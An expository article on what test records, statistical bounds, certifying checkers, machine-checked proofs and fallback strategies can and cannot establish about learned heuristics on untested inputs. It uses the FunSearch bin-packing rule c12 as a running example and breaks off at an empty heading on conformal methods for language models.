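# Tests, statistical guarantees and proofs for learned heuristics on untested cases

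## Learned heuristics and the step from tested to untested cases

A learned heuristic is a decision rule or model produced by training or automated search, without a proof that it is right on every input. Examples include spam filters, neural networks that read medical scans, and short programs found by computer search. People usually accept such a rule because it did well on the inputs they tried. In use, it will meet untested cases, meaning inputs on which nobody has run it and checked the result. How strongly its record on the tried inputs supports a belief about the untested ones depends on what the belief is. This support is harder to judge because people often cannot tell how a learned system reaches its outputs, even when they can read its code or weights.

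### The bin-packing rule c12

Bin packing is a small example. The aim is to pack items of various sizes into as few bins of a fixed capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next is revealed. Workshops face the problem when they cut material to length, and computing centres face it when they assign jobs to machines. The usual rule of thumb, Best Fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it and opens a new bin only if no open bin has room.

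In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used FunSearch, a search system from Google DeepMind, to look for better bin-packing heuristics, starting from Best Fit. A language model writes variants of a short scoring program, an evaluator runs each variant on a set of packing problems and counts the bins, and the variants that score well go back to the model for the next round. For bins of capacity 150 and whole-number item sizes drawn at random from 20 to 100, the best program FunSearch found is called c12 in later work.

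For every bin with room, c12 computes the space that would be left after adding the item and looks up a score for that number in a list of eleven cases. The item goes to the bin with the highest score, or to the earliest such bin if several tie. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, reduced the list to a simpler rule. If any bins would have at most 7 units left, the item goes to the fullest of them. Otherwise, it goes to the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. A bin that would have 8 to 21 units left never gets the item, because an empty bin is always available and scores higher. The simpler rule differs very slightly from the code, which gives leftovers of 4 and 5 the same score and then picks the earlier bin, even if it is not the fuller one. Herrmann and Pallez implemented the simpler rule separately. It used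 the same number of bins as c12 on 68.8% of their test instances and differed by fewer than two bins on all of them.

The rule makes sense because no item is smaller than 20, so a leftover of 10 or 15 units can't be used. If items of 60, 50, 75 and 30 arrive, Best Fit and c12 both put the 60 and the 50 in one bin, leaving 40 units, and the 75 in a second, leaving 75. Best Fit then puts the 30 in the first bin, leaving 10 unusable units there, while c12 puts it in the second, leaving 40 and 45 units free in the two bins. If the last two items are a 40 and a 45, c12 fills both bins exactly and Best Fit needs a third. But if the only remaining item is a 70, Best Fit can put it in the second bin, and c12 has to open a third.

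So either rule can win. In Romera-Paredes and colleagues' tests, c12 won on average in all four public benchmark sets, each with 20 instances. The figures measure how far the bins used exceed a lower bound on the number an optimal packing needs.

| Items per instance | 120 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 5.81% | 6.06% | 5.37% | 4.94% |
| c12 | 5.30% | 4.19% | 3.11% | 2.47% |

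### Why a clean record leaves the next case open

Arithmetic has well-known examples of patterns that hold for many cases and then fail. Leonhard Euler's formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43, 47 and 53. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The failure is easy to see from the algebra, since 40² + 40 + 41 equals 40 × 41 + 41, but the list of forty primes gives no sign of it.

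The Pólya conjecture holds for many more cases before it fails. It concerns a running total over the whole numbers, starting from 1, in which each number adds 1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. The total is 1 at the number 1, and the conjecture is that it is never positive after that. Tanaka (1980), in *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function*, computed the total for every number up to a billion. It stays below zero from 587 to 906,150,255, reaches zero at the next number and is positive at 906,150,257. All the failures in the first billion lie between that point and 906,488,079, a stretch of fewer than 338,000 numbers, or under 0.04% of the range. C. Brian Haselgrove had proved the conjecture false in 1958, by an argument that did not produce a specific number where it fails.

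Comparing c12 with these two examples is not entirely fair. In both, people checked the smallest numbers in order and the failures occurred at larger ones, whereas a tester of c12 can draw inputs at random from the whole range. Also, a packing problem of fixed length has only finitely many inputs, so in principle someone could try them all.

In practice, nobody can test every possible load. There are 81 possible item sizes, so a load of 120 items can take 81¹²⁰ forms, roughly 10²²⁹. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives a much smaller example, a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication a complete test would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform almost none of those multiplications in its working life, but its users still want every one to be right because they do not know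 in advance which few they will need. Dijkstra therefore remarked that testing can serve to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence". People often quote this without its condition, which is that the tester treats the mechanism as a black box and sees only its inputs and outputs. He concluded that the solution was to take the internal structure into account.

David Hume's problem of induction is more fundamental than a lack of time to test every case. His *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, reproduced by Hume Texts Online, separates truths that thought alone can establish, such as that three times five is half of thirty, from matters of fact. The contrary of a matter of fact is always possible because it involves no contradiction. We can conceive, for example, that the sun will not rise tomorrow. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,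 sets out Hume's dilemma about what justifies the step from past to future. A demonstrative argument cannot justify it, because such an argument can only establish something whose denial is contradictory. A probable argument is circular, because it already takes past experience as a guide to the future.

c12 straddles Hume's line. What the program does with a stated sequence of items is arithmetic, and anyone can compute it. Which sequences a warehouse will feed it next month is a matter of fact, and the observation that sizes have always run from 20 to 100 is an observation about earlier months.

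Even someone who grants that the future will resemble the past must still say in which respect. This is Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* counts among the important non-probabilistic treatments of the subject. Goodman defined an object as "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the two descriptions fit the record equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman's answer was that "green" deserves more trust than "grue" because it has a long history of successful use in prediction.

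A grue version of c12 is easy to write. It behaves exactly like c12 for the first 1,000 items of a load, then puts each later item in its own bin. It would match c12 on all 80 benchmark instances, so a search based only on those scores could not distinguish the two programs. Anyone who reads c12's code can see that it has no such clause, but readers have no comparable way to inspect a large neural network.

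### Five claims that a test record might support

The same record, then, is compatible with many different beliefs about untested cases, and a judge has to know which one is under consideration. Five of them come up often. Loss here means the number of bins c12 uses on a load beyond a lower bound, as a fraction of that bound. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) uses the simplest such bound, the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin.

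The most ambitious claim is that the heuristic is right on every input. It needs a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are correct or acceptable. If the specification is "the fewest bins possible", the claim is false for c12 and every other online rule, as the earlier sequences prove. The items 60, 50, 75, 30, 40, 45 add up to exactly 300, and the only way to pack them into two bins puts the 60 with the 50 and the 75 with the 30. A rule that does this has gaps of 40 and 45 after four items. If a 70 comes next and the load ends there, the rule needs a third bin, although two would have been enough (60, 50 and 30 in one, 75 and 70 in the other). The first four items are the same in both loads, so no rule without foreknowledge gets both right. A more modest specification can hold on every input. For example, no bin ever overflows, because the program around c12 only offers it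 bins with room for the item. A claim about every input is a claim about the worst case, the allowed input on which the heuristic does worst. Establishing it requires a proof or a check of every possible input, and one bad input refutes it.

Most published results concern a weaker claim, that the heuristic does well on average over a target distribution. This distribution describes how likely each input is to occur in actual use. For c12, the claim might be that the expected loss is at most 3% for loads of 1,000 items with sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100. Supporting it requires a random sample of such loads that played no part in the search, and some reason to think that the loads in actual use come from the same source. The 2.47% in the table is relevant to this claim, but not to a depot that handles 60 items a day or one where half the parcels have the same size.

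An average leaves a good deal of room for disasters, so a user may want a bound on the loss in the tail, the small fraction of inputs on which the heuristic does worst. "On at most one load in a thousand does c12 lose more than 10%" is a claim of this type. The average does constrain the tail, but only loosely. Because the loss can never be negative, Markov's inequality applies:

P(loss ≥ a) ≤ (average loss) / a

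If the average excess is 2.5%, up to 5% of all loads could still have an excess of 50% or more. Small samples can easily miss the worst loads, since twenty random loads have only about a 2% chance of including one from the worst thousandth. A claim about such rare loads therefore needs thousands of random loads or a proof that limits the excess. Deliberately searching for bad loads can disprove a proposed limit, but it cannot by itself show how often such loads will occur.

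Someone who already runs Best Fit may only want to know whether c12 beats that baseline. A natural way to test this is a paired comparison, in which both rules pack the same loads and the tester looks at the differences, so that a hard load counts against both. Herrmann and Pallez did this on 1,000 random loads of 500 items and found an average gain of 2.0% for c12. They also found that Best Fit does better on average when the load has fewer than about 90 items, and Sim and colleagues found Best Fit ahead overall on a broad collection of other benchmarks. A claim that c12 is better than Best Fit therefore has to specify the loads. Because a rule can beat a poor competitor and still be poor, even a secure win doesn't show how good c12 is in absolute terms.

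The last claim is that a particular packing of a particular load is right. Sometimes the packing itself is enough to confirm this. The five items 60, 50, 75, 30 and 70 add up to 285 and a bin holds 150, so any packing needs at least two bins, and a two-bin packing is optimal regardless of which rule produced it or how that rule performed before. When c12 returns three bins for that load, the same sum shows only that two might have been possible, and somebody has to find a two-bin packing to prove the answer wrong. Where no such check is available, the judge has to rely on a success rate and choose which group of loads to calculate it from. For example, a load of 60 items with sizes between 20 and 100 belongs both to the family of loads on which c12 beat Best Fit in the benchmarks and to the loads of fewer than 90 items, on which Best Fit has the better average.

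### How much evidence is enough

Statistics can measure how strong the evidence for one of these claims is. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that no purely factual inquiry can settle whether that evidence is strong enough to act on. His reasoning, now called the argument from inductive risk, is that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so whoever accepts one must decide that the evidence suffices, and how much suffices depends on how bad a mistake would be. We require far more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. The customary statistical thresholds do not remove the need for this judgment. Rudner quotes a textbook of his day that lists 5%, 1% and 0.3% as the levels in common use and states that they have no rigorous theoretical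 justification.

Elementary decision theory puts a number on the idea. Let q be the probability that the claim is false, C the cost of relying on it if it is false, and B the benefit lost by refusing it if it is true. Relying on the claim pays when qC is smaller than (1 − q)B, which is the same as

q < B / (B + C)

If a mistaken acceptance and a mistaken refusal are equally harmful, acceptance is justified when the probability of error is below one half. If a mistaken acceptance is 999 times as harmful as a mistaken refusal, that probability has to be below one in a thousand.

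Rudner considered the objection that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report how probable it is and leave the decision to others. He answered that reporting a probability of p already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. This is the weakest step in the paper, because an analyst can report an estimate and its uncertainty without treating either as settled. If every report did require accepting a hypothesis, reporting the uncertainty would require accepting another, and so on without end. But the objection doesn't help the person deciding about c12, who will either run it on real loads or not. *Inductive Risk* quotes Heather Douglas's later version of the argument, which fits this case well. She calls for weighing the possible social and ethical consequences of error and setting the burden of proof accordingly.

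The stakes also affect which of the five claims is worth asking for. A workshop that cuts pieces of 20 to 100 centimetres from 150-centimetre bars wastes a few bars on a bad day. It can reasonably adopt c12 because c12's average is better than Best Fit's, provided that the workshop's orders are long and its sizes resemble the benchmark's. A hospital that fits operations of 20 to 100 minutes into 150-minute theatre sessions needs a bound on the tail, because an extra bin is a session with no staff. If one day's list in a thousand went badly wrong, 80 random test lists would have about a 92% chance of including none of these failures.

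## When finite checks or a fallback cover every input

If a hospital knows each day's operations the evening before, it can run c12 that evening, count the theatre sessions in the resulting list, and ask someone to rearrange the list by hand if there are too many. Because it checks every list before using it, the hospital doesn't have to estimate how often c12 will produce a bad one or to have tested that list before. In a few other situations, a limited amount of work also covers every input, but each relies on an assumption that the judge must be able to defend.

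### Checking each answer

Some programs make such a check easy by returning each answer with a witness, which is extra data that a second program can use to confirm the answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011) set out the theory in *Certifying Algorithms*. For an input x, the main program returns an answer y and a witness w, and a checker accepts or rejects the triple (x, y, w). Someone has to prove once that y is a correct answer for x whenever the checker accepts. After that, a user has to trust only the proof and the checker, which is usually much shorter than the main program.

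Take the greatest common divisor of 119 and 84, which is 7. A certifying program returns 7 along with the numbers 5 and −7. The checker confirms that 7 divides both 119 and 84, and that

5 × 119 − 7 × 84 = 595 − 588 = 7

Any number that divides both 119 and 84 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore 7, so no common divisor is larger than 7. This argument would hold even if a neural network had guessed all three numbers.

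A checker protects users from wrong answers, but they still need something to do when it rejects an answer, because it does not supply a replacement. Estimating how often it will reject answers is again a statistical problem.

For a packing, the checker confirms that every item is in exactly one bin and that no bin holds more than 150. It can also compare the number of bins with the lower bound from the total size of the items, which shows the most bins the packing could have wasted, even when it doesn't prove the packing optimal. If c12 uses 410 bins for a load with a lower bound of 400, it uses at most 10 bins, or 2.5%, more than the optimum.

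This limit can be very loose. A hundred items of size 80 add up to 8,000, so the sum gives a minimum of 54 bins, but no two items fit in the same bin, so every packing needs 100. Counting the items larger than 75 gives the right minimum here, because each needs its own bin. No known quick check proves the right minimum for all loads. If every optimal packing had a short proof of optimality that a computer could check quickly, then the problem classes NP and co-NP would be the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different.

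The check also has to come before anyone acts on the answer. A workshop that cuts each piece as its order arrives can check beforehand that the piece fits on the bar, but it can't tell whether the day's packing was wasteful until it has cut the bars.

### Machine-checked proofs and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In mathematics, a proof is the witness for a theorem. People or AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as stated in Lean follows from the axioms, regardless of the author's track record. This makes mathematics an unusually good place to use a learned system that nobody understands.

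On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased internal model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, citing the repository, that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain faults.

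A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the commentator thezvi, puts all three in a cluster without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, but the 17 changes do not give an error rate, because some revisions only clarified a statement or updated a citation and specialists had hardly begun to read the remaining manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the more than half of the manuscripts that have no Lean proof.

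The release contained some results with Lean proofs and others without. For a theorem with a Lean proof, the reader needs to understand the formal statement but not how the model works. For the others, someone has to referee the argument, or the reader has to rely on the model's general record. In an earlier and much smaller release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, every argument had a Lean certificate. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first this time, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected with number theory, his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

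A Lean proof can also differ from the written argument it is meant to formalise. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The chatbot returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted it, which confirms the theorem but does not make the written proof correct.

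Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. One estimate in the written paper bounds a certain function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. They say that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks that the code does reflect a solution of the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters a great deal to a mathematician who plans to reuse the stronger estimate, but little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

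The problem is more serious when the theorem that Lean checked is not the one people wanted. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem. A critical blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem excludes that form unless the solver also establishes further properties. If the critic is right, OpenAI's description is misleading even though the formal proof is sound. A physicist has to compare the formal statement with the description, because Lean has access only to the formal statement. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, says the published assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material were mainly a check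 that the Lean version agrees with the claims in words.

### When the structure makes a few tests conclusive

Sometimes a tester knows enough about a program that a few tests can show whether it is correct on every input. Suppose the program computes a polynomial of degree at most d, and the right answers are also given by a polynomial of degree at most d. If the two agree at d + 1 different points, they agree everywhere, because their difference is also a polynomial of degree at most d, and such a polynomial can have at most d zeros unless it is zero everywhere.

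For example, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2. If a program computes a polynomial of degree at most 2 and returns 0, 1 and 3 for n = 0, 1 and 2, it is right for every n. Without the limit on the degree, the three results leave the next one open. The formula

n(n + 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)

also gives 0, 1 and 3, but at n = 3 it gives 12 instead of 6. More tests can't supply the missing limit, because some polynomial of higher degree fits any finite list of results. A tester has to get it from somewhere else, such as the code.

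c12 has a structure that is just as useful. Its score for a bin depends only on the space that would be left there, which is a whole number from 0 to 130. A tester can run the scoring program on all 131 values and write down the results. This table then determines what c12 does on every one of the 10²²⁹ possible loads of 120 items. If someone replaced the list of scores with a neural network whose only input was the leftover space, the same 131 runs would describe the network completely, however opaque its weights were.

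The tester still has to know that the score depends on nothing else. The grue version of c12, which changes its behaviour after 1,000 items, would give the same 131 results at the start of a load. The table shows where each item will go, but working out how many bins c12 will need on its worst load takes a proof about the rule itself.

Many systems retain information from one input to the next. The simplest model of such a system is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state and the next input determine its output and its next state. Suppose the specification is a machine with n states and the device under test is a machine with at most m. If they give the same outputs on every input sequence of length n + m − 1, they give the same outputs on sequences of any length.

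The proof groups the n + m states of the two machines so that two states are in the same group if no sequence of length k can tell them apart. For k = 0 there is one group. Each time k increases by one, either at least one group splits or the grouping never changes again. Since n + m states can form at most n + m groups, there are at most n + m − 1 splits, so sequences longer than n + m − 1 don't distinguish any more states.

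A turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. If the device under test has at most three states, the tester must try all 16 input sequences of length four. A faulty turnstile that opens without a coin on every thousandth push would pass all 16, but it needs at least 1,000 states to keep count, so the assumption of three states excludes it. If the tester can assume only a limit of 1,000 states, the sequences must have length 1,001, and there are more than 10³⁰⁰ of them. Better test suites are far smaller, but their size still grows exponentially with the number of states the device may have beyond those in the specification, and a single kilobyte of memory allows 2⁸¹⁹² states.

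Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* that assuming a bound on the number of states is typically unrealistic for a black box. They use the theory to find bugs instead. Their method builds a state model from the system's responses, looks for violations of the specification in the model, and tries each one on the real system. They tested it on 77 models of real protocol implementations and controllers. Where a complete model could be learned, the method found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed to learn the whole model before checking it. If the method finds no violation, that does not prove the system meets its specification.

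### Correcting a program that is usually right

A program that makes mistakes on a few inputs can sometimes give a reliable answer on all of them, if the user asks about other inputs and combines the results. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993) developed this idea in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*. Their simplest case is a linear function, for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). It follows that

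f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. Suppose that the inputs are whole numbers modulo some N, which means that counting starts again from 0 after N − 1, and that a program P gives the right value of f on at least 95% of them. To find f(x), the user picks r at random and computes P(x + r) − P(r).

Suppose the function is 7x modulo 101, and P is wrong on five of the 101 inputs, including x = 20, where it returns 0. If r is 33, the user runs P on 53 and 33 instead of 20, and gets 68 and 29. The difference is 39, which is the right answer, since 7 × 20 = 140 and 140 − 101 = 39.

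Because r is random, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any input, even though x is fixed. Each therefore has at most a 5% chance of being one that P gets wrong, and the chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 10%. The user repeats this 15 times with a fresh r and takes the majority answer. That answer can be wrong only if at least eight of the 15 votes are wrong, which has a probability of at most

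Σₖ₌₈¹⁵ C(15, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.000034

or about one in 30,000. The price is 30 runs of the program instead of one.

This turns a claim about the average input into a claim about every input. The remaining chance of error comes from the user's own choices of r, so it is equally small for an input nobody has tried and for one an opponent picked because P fails on it. But the user has to know that the true function is linear, and P must not change its answers in response to earlier questions. The user also needs evidence for the 5% limit on errors, which a random sample with known answers can provide.

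If no correct answers are available, the user can test whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y) for random pairs. Passing this test nearly always shows that P is close to some linear function, but that function may be the wrong one. For example, a program that returns 8x modulo 101 passes every time. One known value reveals the error, because the true function gives 7 at x = 1 and this program gives 8.

Similar methods work for matrix multiplication and for polynomials. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) uses them to evaluate models that may have seen their test data. These methods depend on an identity that links the answer for any input to the answers for random inputs. Nobody knows of an identity that links the best packing of a particular load to the best packings of random loads, so the methods cannot be used for c12.

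### Limiting the loss with a fallback

Best Fit can serve as a fallback for c12 when the whole load is known in advance. The workshop can simulate both rules and use whichever packing has fewer bins, so it never uses more bins than Best Fit would. Best Fit has the better average on short loads, but the workshop doesn't need to decide where short loads end. If it has to cut each piece as its order arrives, it can't switch to the other packing afterwards, so it needs a way to use a learned rule without relying on it completely.

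Research on algorithms with predictions studies decisions of this type. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar, 2018) uses the standard ski rental problem. Renting skis costs 1 a day, buying them costs 100, and the skier doesn't know how many days the season will last. The best choice in hindsight is to buy at once if the season lasts at least 100 days and to rent throughout if it is shorter. A skier without a forecast can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100, which never costs more than about twice the best possible amount.

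Now suppose a learned model forecasts the length of the season. A skier who obeys a forecast of 60 days will keep renting, and if the season lasts 1,000 days, will pay 1,000 instead of 100. Purohit and colleagues let the skier choose a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. The skier buys on day 100λ if the forecast is at least 100 days, and on day 100/λ if it is shorter. With λ = 0.5, these are day 50 and day 200.

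| Forecast | Actual season | Skier pays | Best possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | 60 days | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Under 100 days | 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The second and fourth rows show the worst outcome after each type of forecast. In general, the skier pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible amount if the forecast is right and at most 1 + 1/λ times that amount if it is wrong. For λ = 0.5, these limits are 1.5 and 3. A skier who trusts the forecast more could choose λ = 0.2, which gives limits of 1.2 and 6.

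These limits hold for every season and every forecasting model, and nobody has to understand how the model works. But they can cost the skier money. Someone who followed a correct forecast of a long season would have bought skis on the first day and paid 100 instead of 149. Whether the protection is worth the extra cost depends on how often the forecast is right, which is not part of the guarantee. A limit of three times the best possible cost may also be too weak to be useful. The hospital, for example, could not staff three times as many theatre sessions as it needs. The calculation also depends on knowing the prices, so that the skier can compare the cost of each mistake in advance.

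### Tasks without a checkable specification

For many tasks, nobody can write a test that separates good answers from bad ones. When a neural network reads a chest scan and reports no tumour, the image contains nothing that a simple checker could use to confirm this. A biopsy might confirm it, but a hospital can't do one on every patient the network clears. The right reading of one scan also can't be calculated from the readings of random others. Sending doubtful scans to a radiologist is a reasonable fallback, but radiologists make mistakes too, and the network may be confident about the scans it gets wrong, in which case the radiologist wouldn't see them.

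Part of a task may still be checkable. If a language model summarises a contract, a program can confirm that every date and sum of money in the summary also appears in the contract, but not that the summary includes the clause the client needed to know about. A lawyer can judge that by reading both documents, which takes longer than reading the contract alone. A law firm might do this for a few hundred summaries, but a client who has to do it for every contract has no use for the summaries.

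## What a fresh random sample supports

Suppose a law firm cannot check every contract summary a language model has written. Its lawyers pick 300 of the summarised contracts at random, compare each one with its summary, and find no missing clause. This is evidence that omissions are uncommon in the unchecked summaries too, because if they were common, the sample would probably have included one. Probability theory can quantify this evidence, and the calculation does not depend on how the model works.

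### No failures in n cases

Let p be the failure rate, the probability that a heuristic fails on an input drawn from the target distribution. If the n test cases are independent draws from that distribution, the chance that the heuristic passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises, and it reaches 5% when

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

A heuristic with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independent random cases without a failure. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. A heuristic with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every case, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is 1% after 300 cases with no failures and 0.3% after 1,000. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence,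 the 3 becomes 4.6.

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. A single failure in 1,000 cases raises the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%. A hospital that tests c12 on 80 random operating lists and finds no bad one gets a bound of 3.7%, or about one day in 27. To lower the bound to one day in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 lists with no bad one, which would take twelve years at 250 lists a year.

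The formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs or the size of the program. A thousand random loads therefore give the same bound whether there are a million possible loads or 10²²⁹, and whether the program is c12, with its eleven cases, or a neural network with billions of weights. This is the great advantage of random sampling for opaque systems. But the bound doesn't identify the inputs that make up the remaining 0.3%.

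### Fixing an average

To guarantee anything about an average, the tester needs a quantity with known limits. c12's loss as a fraction of the lower bound could exceed 1, so the tester can use the share of its bins in excess of the lower bound, which is always between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent values of this share is likely to be from the true average.

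The proof starts from Markov's inequality. Let D be the sum of the n deviations from the true average. For any positive number s, D is at least nt exactly when e^(sD) is at least e^(snt), and Markov's inequality says that the probability of this is at most the average of e^(sD) divided by e^(snt). Because the draws are independent, the average of e^(sD) is a product of n factors. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most e^(s²/8) when the values lie between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snt), which is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²). Allowing for errors in both directions doubles this:

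P(the sample average is off by t or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

With t = 0.01 and a limit of 5% on the right-hand side, n must be at least ln 40 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 loads. Halving t to 0.005 requires four times as many loads.

This is more than most testers would expect, because the inequality covers every possible pattern of losses. If c12's losses have a standard deviation of 0.02, the usual large-sample formula gives a margin of 0.01 with only 16 loads. But that standard deviation is estimated from the sample. If a rule wasted nearly all its bins on one load in a hundred, its average loss would be about one percentage point higher, yet a sample of 16 loads would include none of those loads 85% of the time.

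The tester must also say which average the sample is meant to estimate. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a language model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure and not on the second, because estimates of the second also depend on which questions are in the benchmark. c12 always packs a given load in the same way, so its 2.47% on the 20 largest benchmark loads is exact. It is uncertain as an estimate of the average over all loads of 1,000 items.

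### What "95% confidence" refers to

The 95% attached to a bound describes the method that produced it. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) defines a 95% confidence interval as the output of a procedure that produces intervals containing the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Once the sample is drawn, c12's failure rate is either below 0.3% or not. Jerzy Neyman, who created the theory, asked whether one could then say that the true value has a 95% probability of lying within the computed limits, and answered "obviously in the negative".

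Suppose a company tests 1,000 heuristics on 300 fresh cases each, and every heuristic fails on 1.1% of inputs. About 36 will pass all 300 cases by luck, and the company will wrongly conclude that their failure rates are below 1%. The method's guarantee still holds, because even one failure raises the bound to about 1.6%, so the bounds for the other 964 are true. But someone who looks only at the heuristics that passed every case will see only false bounds.

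So the 5% can't replace q in the decision rule q < B / (B + C), where q is the probability that the claim is false. Finding q also requires a prior, an assumption about how likely each failure rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the test, 1,000 clean cases leave a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%. The number is nearly the same, but it now depends on the prior, and a company that knows most of its candidates are poor should not assume that all rates are equally likely. The two readings are easy to confuse. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, found that misunderstandings of confidence intervals are common even among people with long experience and advanced education.

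### Conformal prediction

A hospital planning its operating lists also needs to know how far off the forecast for one operation might be. Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to each new model output.

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to forecast how long operations will take. The hospital picks 99 operations that played no part in training, called the calibration cases, and gives each one a score equal to the number of minutes between the forecast and the actual time. It takes the 90th smallest score, say 25 minutes. When the network forecasts 70 minutes for a new operation, the hospital plans for anything from 45 to 95 minutes. This range will contain the actual time with a probability of at least 90%.

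This follows from ranking the new operation's score together with the other 99. If every order of the 100 operations is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st (smallest) to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking between 1st and 90th, in which case it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. For n calibration cases and an allowed miss rate α, the general rule is to take the calibration score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*).

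The argument doesn't require the network to be accurate. An inaccurate one has large errors on the calibration cases and so gets wide ranges. The method also works when the output is a label. For a calibration scan, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. For a new scan, each possible diagnosis is scored the same way, and the hospital gets a list of those whose score is within the threshold. A long list is a sign that the diagnosis is uncertain.

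The 90% coverage is an average over inputs and is not guaranteed for each one. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. If the ranges are right for everyone in the first group and wrong for everyone in the second, coverage is still 90%. In the hospital, the second group might be the emergencies. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that, without assumptions about the distribution, a method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual input only if its ranges have infinite average length. The hospital can calibrate separately on 99 emergencies to get 90% coverage for emergencies as a group, but this still doesn't guarantee 90% for a particular patient.

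The 90% is also an average over calibration samples. With 99 cases, the hospital's actual coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so it could easily be 86%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which usually puts coverage between 88% and 92%.

### Conformal methods for language models

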